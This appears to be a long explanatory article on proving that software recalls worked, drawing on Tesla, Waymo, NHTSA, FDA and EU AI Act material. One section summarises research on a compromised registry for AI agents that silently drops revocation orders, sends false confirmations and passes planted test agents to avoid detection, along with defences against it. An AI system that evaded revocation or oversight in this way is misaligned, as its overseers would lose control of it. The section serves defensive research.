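Tesla warned owners that it might refuse warranty repairs whether or not the module had caused the damage. Manufacturers can reasonably decline to pay for damage that a modification caused, but a blanket refusal keeps owners away from the workshops that could remove the unsafe software. The carmaker could offer to restore any car for free, without asking how 4.2 got there. It should also let independent garages register replacement computers, because otherwise legitimate repairs will look like tampering.

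Electrek objects that Tesla can wake a car and scan its software configuration without the owner's knowledge. To check a revocation, a carmaker doesn't need a full driving history. It needs only an identifier for the car, the hashes of what the car loaded and the time, and it can delete these after closing the case. But Tesla seems to have found the modules by looking at how cars behaved, and hashes might not have revealed them. A carmaker that collects only hashes protects its customers' privacy better but will probably miss more modified cars.

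### If someone seizes the revocation channel

A channel that can disable a feature in 40,000 cars is also a target for attackers. Someone who controls it could switch off every sign reader, or block a real revocation order and send back a false confirmation.

*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) demonstrates attacks on SAGA, a system that controls which AI agents may contact one another. Owners revoke their agents through a central registry. A compromised registry can discard a revocation request and return a false acknowledgement, so the owner believes the agent has lost its access.

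One of their defences is to test the registry with an agent made for the purpose. The owner registers it, revokes it and then tries to reach it. If that succeeds, the revocation didn't work. Suppose an owner runs *m* checks every *δ* seconds, the registry cheats on a share *α* of requests, and each check has a chance *q* of noticing when it does. The expected time to detection is

*δ* ÷ (1 − (1 − *αq*)^*m*).

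In the researchers' experiment, the registry cheated on 30 per cent of requests, and the owner ran three useful checks every 15 seconds, each certain to detect cheating if it occurred. The formula gives an average detection time of about 23 seconds.

The calculation assumes that the registry cheats at random and can't recognise the tests. An attacker who wants to keep one particular agent running only needs to drop that agent's revocation. The registry can then handle every test correctly, so the tests will never reveal the attack.

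Monitoring covers that case. A separate program compares every request with the change it should cause in the database, and in the experiment it detected every attack after a short delay. But someone has to run the monitor on records that the registry can't alter, and the researchers give that job to the cloud operator. Their strongest design prevents false changes by keeping several copies of the registry and requiring most of them to agree. It needs four copies to tolerate one that gives false answers.

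| Defence | Requests handled, compared with the unprotected system |
|---|---|
| Monitoring every request | About 95% |
| Testing with planted agents | About 85% |
| Agreement among several copies | About 1% |

Despite the last figure, the delay for one request may be tolerable. With agents and servers spread across several continents, contacting the registry took about 2.5 seconds instead of 0.3, while the agents' models took 8 to 34 seconds to do their part of the work. Laws and colleagues also propose using the slower design only for the most sensitive agents.

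The carmaker can test its own channel with a few cars it keeps for the purpose. It installs a harmless marked version, revokes it through the normal service and has a technician check what each car is running. As with the agents, this won't expose an attacker who drops orders only for selected customers' cars.

Requiring several signatures, as The Update Framework allows, protects against forged orders. But if three of five key holders must sign, the carmaker can't act when three are unreachable. It might accept two signatures for switching off the display, which is easy to reverse, and require four for raising an anti-rollback counter. Requiring signatures doesn't stop an attacker from dropping orders, since the attacker doesn't need a signature to do that.

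A public transparency log helps prevent secret revocation orders and detect undelivered ones. If cars reject any order that isn't in the log, nobody can secretly disable the cars of one customer or one region. Outsiders can also compare the logged orders with those their own cars received, and ask about any that are missing. However, if the log broke down, genuine revocations would be delayed. The carmaker could let an emergency order take effect before it is logged, but have it expire after a day if it still isn't in the log.

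The carmaker can also limit what any remote order can do. If the cars' hardware stops remote orders from reaching the brakes and steering, a thief with all five keys could turn off drivers' speed-limit displays but couldn't stop a car on the motorway.

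## Checking that the hazard is gone and closing the recall

Suppose all 40,000 cars have installed version 4.3 of the sign reader, and every attestation is genuine. The carmaker has shown that version 4.2 no longer runs, but it must still show that drivers see the right limit at roadworks. In two American recalls, manufacturers installed a remedy in most or all of their cars, but the same kinds of incident happened again in updated cars.

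### Tesla's Autopilot remedy

Tesla's Autopilot recall reached nearly 99 per cent of two million cars in two years. But on 25 April 2024, four months into the recall, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ24009), an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes in updated cars and the agency's own preliminary tests.

The recall was about drivers who stop paying attention, or who don't realise that Autopilot has stopped steering. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy.

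| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| A driver nudges the wheel, which cancels the steering but leaves the speed control on | An optional setting that makes the nudge cancel both |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
| Drivers stop attending as soon as they switch it on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers keep ignoring warnings | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs |
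| Warnings are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

NHTSA found 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy installed. In nine, the car hit something in its path. In six, the car lost its grip on a slippery road, and in the other five, the driver had accidentally cancelled the steering.

The optional setting was meant to address that last kind of crash. In cars already on the road, it stayed off until the owner turned it on in a menu, and the owner could turn it off again. NHTSA's testers changed it while driving. Yet Tesla could count a car as remedied once the car had installed the update, whether the setting was on or off.

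The testers also compared the warnings before and after the update with the camera obscured, and could not identify any difference in when the warnings began. That result covers only one condition, but a driver who dislikes the warnings could presumably create it by taping over the camera.

Twenty crashes don't prove that the remedy did nothing. Comparing crash rates requires knowing how far the cars drove, and the six crashes on slippery roads may have had little to do with drivers' attention. Tesla had released a separate update to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, and NHTSA asked why that update wasn't part of the recall.

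NHTSA also asked for the missing figures, which were weekly mileage for Autopilot with the remedy, Autopilot without it, and driving with Autopilot off. It requested weekly counts of hands-on-wheel warnings and of cars with the optional setting turned on as well. Warnings are much more frequent than crashes, so a change in them would show up sooner. But owners who updated first may drive differently from those who waited, so simply comparing the two groups could mislead.

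The query's status in November 2026 is uncertain. NHTSA does not seem to have closed it or upgraded it to a fuller investigation.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo had repaired every affected car before it filed its school-bus recall. Its software contained a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 a new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing lights sometimes drove on, because the software had calculated that they were in the bus's way.

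Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known event to 22 September. A Waymo committee approved a fix on 30 October, and the company installed it in stages on all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December.

In between, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that the fix wasn't working. In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD counted 19 illegal passes since the school year began, or 1.5 a week. Five came after a 5 November letter in which, according to the district, Waymo said that updates were in place.

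Any of the cars involved in the five violations the district cited might still have been waiting for the update. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the 19 violations ended on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished the installation. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* repeats the district's point about the five violations and gives 17 November as the date of the update, so a reader could easily conclude that the cars had already been repaired.

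The later incidents are stronger evidence. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports that a Waymo car passed a school bus on 1 December. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports three more incidents in December and one on 12 January, bringing the total to 24. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds one on 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports another on 25 March.

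| Dates | Violations in Austin | Software on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November 2025 | 14 | The faulty release, from about mid-September |
| 5 to 17 November | 5 | Faulty or repaired, depending on the car |
| 18 November to 14 January 2026 | 6 | Repaired |
| 25 March | 1 | Repaired, perhaps with later updates |

At least seven repaired cars passed school buses in one city, so the fix did not end the behaviour, though it may have made it rarer.

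#### A different cause

The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, has published preliminary findings on the incident of 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a question to a remote human assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

On that account, the software fault that Waymo had repaired may not have recurred, because the car stayed stopped until a person gave it the wrong answer. A test of the repaired rule alone would have missed such an error, which puts a child crossing the road in the same danger. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* put the length of the investigation at 12 to 14 months, which would mean a result in early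 2027.

The district had asked Waymo to stop driving in Austin while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. The 12 January incident happened at 7:55 a.m., within the hours the district had named.

#### NHTSA's new query

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

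The incident rate may have fallen even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in the ten weeks before the fix and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it, 60 per cent would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2 to 0.9. The real totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). In Austin, most of the known violations came before the fix was complete, so NHTSA's count must include many other incidents.

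Citations can miss violations, which weakens Waymo's statement about them. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known event, which happened on 22 September and never led to a citation. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that all 519 of Austin's buses carry cameras, which makes Austin unusually good at catching violations. A district without cameras might issue no citations no matter how the cars behave.

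Waymo also maintains that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. Koopman (2026), in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, calls the cars' record "shockingly bad" by comparison. Settling this requires data on how many stopped buses each group encountered and how many of them it passed. The answer would help determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but not whether the November fix worked, since a car can be safer than a human driver and still have the fault.

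### Testing the replacement

The carmaker should first test the old version, 4.2, on a thousand stored pictures of roadworks signs, including those from the original complaints, and count the errors. If 4.2 reads every sign correctly, the test can't detect the fault, so a perfect score for the new version, 4.3, wouldn't show that the fault is gone.

The carmaker then runs 4.3 on the same pictures, with the camera and settings that customers have. Suppose 4.2 misreads 212 of the thousand and 4.3 misreads none. By the arithmetic used earlier for inspected cars, 4.3 could still misread up to 0.3 per cent of such signs. Engineers may also have used some of these pictures to develop 4.3, so the carmaker should keep a second set that the engineers have never seen.

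Replaying past failures with the updated software can show that a fix is only partial. Tesla had updated Full Self-Driving to handle poor visibility, such as glare or fog. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that the update might have prevented only three of nine crashes linked to the system. That estimate is rough, because nobody can know how each driver would have reacted to an earlier warning, but it is more useful than knowing only that the update was installed.

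Passing a test in a simplified setting is weaker evidence that the hazard is gone. The Austin district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. According to a district official, two or three more violations followed. The original fault depended on how the software predicted other vehicles' movements, and the car park may not have had enough traffic to trigger it. The direction from which the car approaches also matters. NHTSA's 2025 inquiry into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses began with a car that came out of a side street and turned across the front of the bus (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

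#### Other routes to the same behaviour

After testing the repair itself, the carmaker looks for other ways in which a driver could still see 80 where the sign says 30.

| Route | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Stored data: the map still holds limits that 4.2 read | Cover the camera at a known roadworks site and see which limit appears |
| A person: support staff can confirm a limit the model is unsure of | Send them test pictures without telling them, and count wrong answers |
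| A setting: an owner can switch off part of the fix | Test with every setting that owners can choose |
| A later release: a change elsewhere brings the fault back | Run the same pictures before every release |
| Another component: the camera software distorts the sign | Run 4.3 on pictures taken by each type of camera |

Both recalls show that the fourth route needs a permanent test, because a remedy that works when first tested may stop working after another year of updates. Waymo's rule about priority vehicles was in its software before August 2025 but caused this trouble only after engineers changed a different part. Tesla later changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring it had introduced as a remedy, and NHTSA wanted to know why.

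### How long to watch

Tests cover only the situations somebody thought of, so the carmaker also has to watch what happens on the road. How long it must watch depends on how often incidents happened before the fix.

Suppose drivers had been reporting two confirmed misreadings a week, and the reports stop. If incidents occur independently at an average rate of *r* a week, the chance of seeing none in *T* weeks is

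e^(−*rT*).

If incidents average two a week, a week with none will happen by chance 14 per cent of the time, and two such weeks in a row about 2 per cent. Two weeks without incidents are therefore good evidence that something has changed, but poor evidence that the hazard is gone, because a fix that removed only half the incidents would produce the same result 14 per cent of the time.

The table gives the number of quiet weeks after which the chance of such a silence falls to 5 per cent.

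| What the carmaker wants to rule out | Incidents per week in that case | Quiet weeks needed |
|---|---|---|
| The fix did nothing | 2 | 1.5 |
| It removed only half the incidents | 1 | 3 |
| It removed only 90 per cent | 0.2 | 15 |
| It removed only 99 per cent | 0.02 | 150 |

In general, *T* quiet weeks rule out a rate above about 3 ÷ *T* a week. The carmaker has to decide beforehand what rate it could accept. Fifteen weeks might be enough for a speed-limit display that drivers can check against the sign. Where even one more incident in a year would be unacceptable, the carmaker would need about three quiet years, which is too long to wait to close a recall, so most of the evidence has to come from tests.

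If one incident occurs, the carmaker can no longer claim that the behaviour has stopped. It may still be able to show that the behaviour is rare enough, but a single incident raises the upper limit on the rate to about 4.7 ÷ *T*, so ruling out a rate of 0.2 a week takes 24 weeks instead of 15. The carmaker should find the cause before counting the incident against the fix, because a misreading by a car that had never installed 4.3 doesn't count.

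#### Counting only the weeks that matter

Comparing violations per calendar week can easily mislead, as the Austin figures show. The district reported five violations in the eight weeks from 18 November to 12 January. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, 12 would be expected, and the chance of five or fewer would be 2 per cent. On those numbers, the fix seems to have helped.

But schools were probably closed for about three of the eight weeks. At the old rate, five school weeks would have produced 7.5 violations on average, with a 24 per cent chance of five or fewer. So in mid-January the count was nearly useless as evidence of improvement. Counting only school weeks helps Waymo later on. The period from April to early November had roughly 20 of them. If no city issued a citation and Austin's cameras were working throughout that period, the rate in Austin had probably fallen below 0.15 a week,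 a tenth of what it had been.

For the same reason, weeks without incident count as evidence about the sign reader only while there are roadworks. Counting the signs the cars pass would be better. To rule out an error rate above one in 5,000, the carmaker needs about 15,000 readings with no error. A fleet of 40,000 cars might collect them in a day, although someone has to check the readings against the actual signs.

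A restriction also stops evidence about the repair from accumulating. If Waymo had kept its cars off the road when school buses were running, Austin would have recorded few violations or none, whether or not the repaired software worked. An operator can keep the restriction for driverless cars and gather evidence in cars with a trained driver ready to brake.

The carmaker also has to make sure that drivers keep reporting misreadings. Drivers complain less once they hear that a fault has been fixed, and some give up after complaining twice. The carmaker can estimate the share of misreadings that get reported by placing a few temporary signs on a test route, sending ordinary drivers past them and counting how many wrong readings they report. If they report one in ten, then two reports a week before the fix meant about 20 misreadings a week, and a month with few reports after it is weaker evidence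 that the fault is gone than it seems.

### What the faulty version left behind

Replacing a model doesn't correct what it has already produced. If the hospital's letter-writing model had doubled the infant dose in six letters a day for 30 days before the pharmacist noticed, 180 families may have the wrong instructions at home.

The hospital can find those letters quickly if it recorded which model version drafted each one. It should phone the families, starting with the newest letters, because those children are the most likely to still be taking the medicine. It should also correct the copies in patients' records and those held by their family doctors, or another doctor may repeat the dose. If it deleted the logs along with the model, somebody will have to read every letter from that month.

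For the carmaker, the main remaining problem is the speed limits that 4.2 added to the shared map. If each entry records which version made it, the carmaker can delete all of those limits and let cars running 4.3 read the signs again. Drivers may also have been fined for speeds that their car's display showed as legal. The carmaker can't cancel the fines, but it can give each driver the dates when the display was unreliable.

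Operators often find it harder to count what the software left behind than to count its copies. A practical approach is to list everything the software could write to, such as files, messages, other systems and people's records, and to report whether someone has corrected, accepted or failed to find what it left in each.

### What the law requires

US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in a vehicle to notify NHTSA and remedy it. Smith argues that an update sent to fix a safety problem is therefore a recall, however easy it was to deliver. Waymo had already finished its update when Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed on 24 November 2025 to ask whether the company had a fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed the recall 16 days later.

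A recall filing has to describe the remedy. When Waymo recalled its cars over flooded roads before it had a permanent fix, NHTSA (2026) told the company to supply the description in an amended report. Manufacturers then report each quarter how many vehicles have been recalled, remedied, found unreachable and removed from use. The form has no column for whether the remedy works. By these counts, Waymo's school-bus recall was complete on the day the company filed it.

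NHTSA can ask a manufacturer to prove that a recall worked, but it has to open an inquiry first. Federal law then allows the agency to hold a hearing and order the manufacturer to do more. This process relies heavily on outsiders, such as a school district with cameras on its buses, to notice that the incidents are continuing.

Closing an investigation does not certify that a product is safe. In April 2026, NHTSA ended its investigation of a Tesla feature that moves a car by remote control. Tesla had improved the feature through several software updates, and the agency judged the incidents too rare and too minor for further action, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Electrek notes that NHTSA expressly declined to rule out a defect and can reopen the investigation.

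#### The FDA's effectiveness checks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices as well as medicines, goes beyond counts. Its recall rules, in Title 21 of the federal regulations, describe five levels of effectiveness checks, in which the company contacts the customers who received the product to verify that they heard about the recall and acted on it.

| Level | Share of customers to contact |
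|---|---|
| A | All |
| B | More than 10 per cent but fewer than all, decided case by case |
| C | 10 per cent |
| D | 2 per cent |
| E | None |

Suppose a company recalls the software in insulin pumps that it has sold to 5,000 clinics. In a level A effectiveness check, it contacts all of them, and in a level D check, only 100. A clinic that says it installed the update passes, even if the new software still gives the wrong dose, because the check covers the recall notice and the customer's response. The FDA ends a recall when the company has made all reasonable efforts and it is reasonable to assume that the product has been removed or corrected to a degree that matches the hazard.

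#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines both recall and withdrawal as "any measure aiming to" achieve a result, so an order that half the fleet never receives could still count as a recall.

The EU AI Act's duties are stricter than its definitions. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk AI system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell its distributors and users. If the system is dangerous, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities. Article 72 requires providers to collect performance data throughout a system's life and evaluate whether it still complies. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring ongoing evidence that a corrective action worked, but it doesn't set an observation period or an acceptable incident rate.

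Companies don't have to meet these duties yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Cars fall mostly under separate vehicle-approval law.

The rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are further along, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. An evaluation could show whether a dangerous behaviour has stopped, but the Commission decides case by case whether to do one. Even if the Commission ordered a recall of published weights, the practical limits described earlier would still apply.

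| Rule | What the company supplies | Proof that the hazard has ended? |
|---|---|---|
| US recall filing | The defect, the number of vehicles and the remedy | No |
| US quarterly reports | Four counts | No |
| NHTSA recall query | Incidents, mileage, tests and whatever else NHTSA requests | Yes, if NHTSA opens one |
| FDA effectiveness checks | Replies from a share of customers | No, only that customers heard and acted |
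| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Corrective action and notices | The system must comply again, but the article sets no test |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Performance data over the system's life | Partly |
| Commission powers over general-purpose models | Documents and access for an evaluation | Yes, if the Commission asks |

An operator that follows only the routine American rules can close a case without testing the remedy, so it will need its own standard for closing one.

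### The closing report

NHTSA's questions to Waymo are a good starting point for that standard. The agency asked which software version each car was running during each incident, whether remote assistance was involved, and how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. For every software change, it asked whether and when Waymo had withdrawn the unmodified version, and whether the changed part was interchangeable with earlier ones.

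The carmaker's closing report might look like this, with invented figures.

| Part of the report | The carmaker's entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard and cause | Version 4.2, identified by hash, reads some temporary 30 signs as 80. Engineers reproduced the fault and traced it to mislabelled training pictures |
| Fleet | 40,000 cars, plus 310 replacement computers found at garages after the first report |
| Status of the cars | 39,420 confirmed on approved software, 12 still running 4.2, 568 unknown |
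| Test of the fix | On 1,000 pictures, 4.2 made 212 errors and 4.3 made none. An outside laboratory repeated the test with its own pictures |
| Other routes | Map, owner settings, support staff and all three camera types tested. The pictures are now part of every release test |
| Field record | No confirmed misreading by 4.3 in 15 weeks with roadworks, a period chosen before the update went out. Three misreadings by cars that had not updated |
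| Leftovers | All map entries from 4.2 deleted. Letters sent to drivers with the dates of the fault, 640 of them returned undelivered |
| Remaining risk | Up to 580 cars may still run 4.2. The safety director, who does not manage the sign reader's budget, accepted this in writing |
| Reopening | Any confirmed misreading by 4.3, or any car that returns to 4.2 after attesting to 4.3 |
| Records kept | Hashes, signed orders, attestations, test pictures and incident reports, with a named person responsible for them |

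Each entry needs a date and the name of whoever checked it. The engineers who wrote the fix should not be the only people who test it or decide that monitoring can stop.

The carmaker should keep its controls in place after it signs the report. Version 4.2 should stay on the deny list, the anti-rollback counter should stay at its current value, and 4.3 should remain available to any car that connects to the update server. Some of the 568 unknown cars are probably scrap, but one may return to the road after three years in storage, still misreading a 30 sign as 80.
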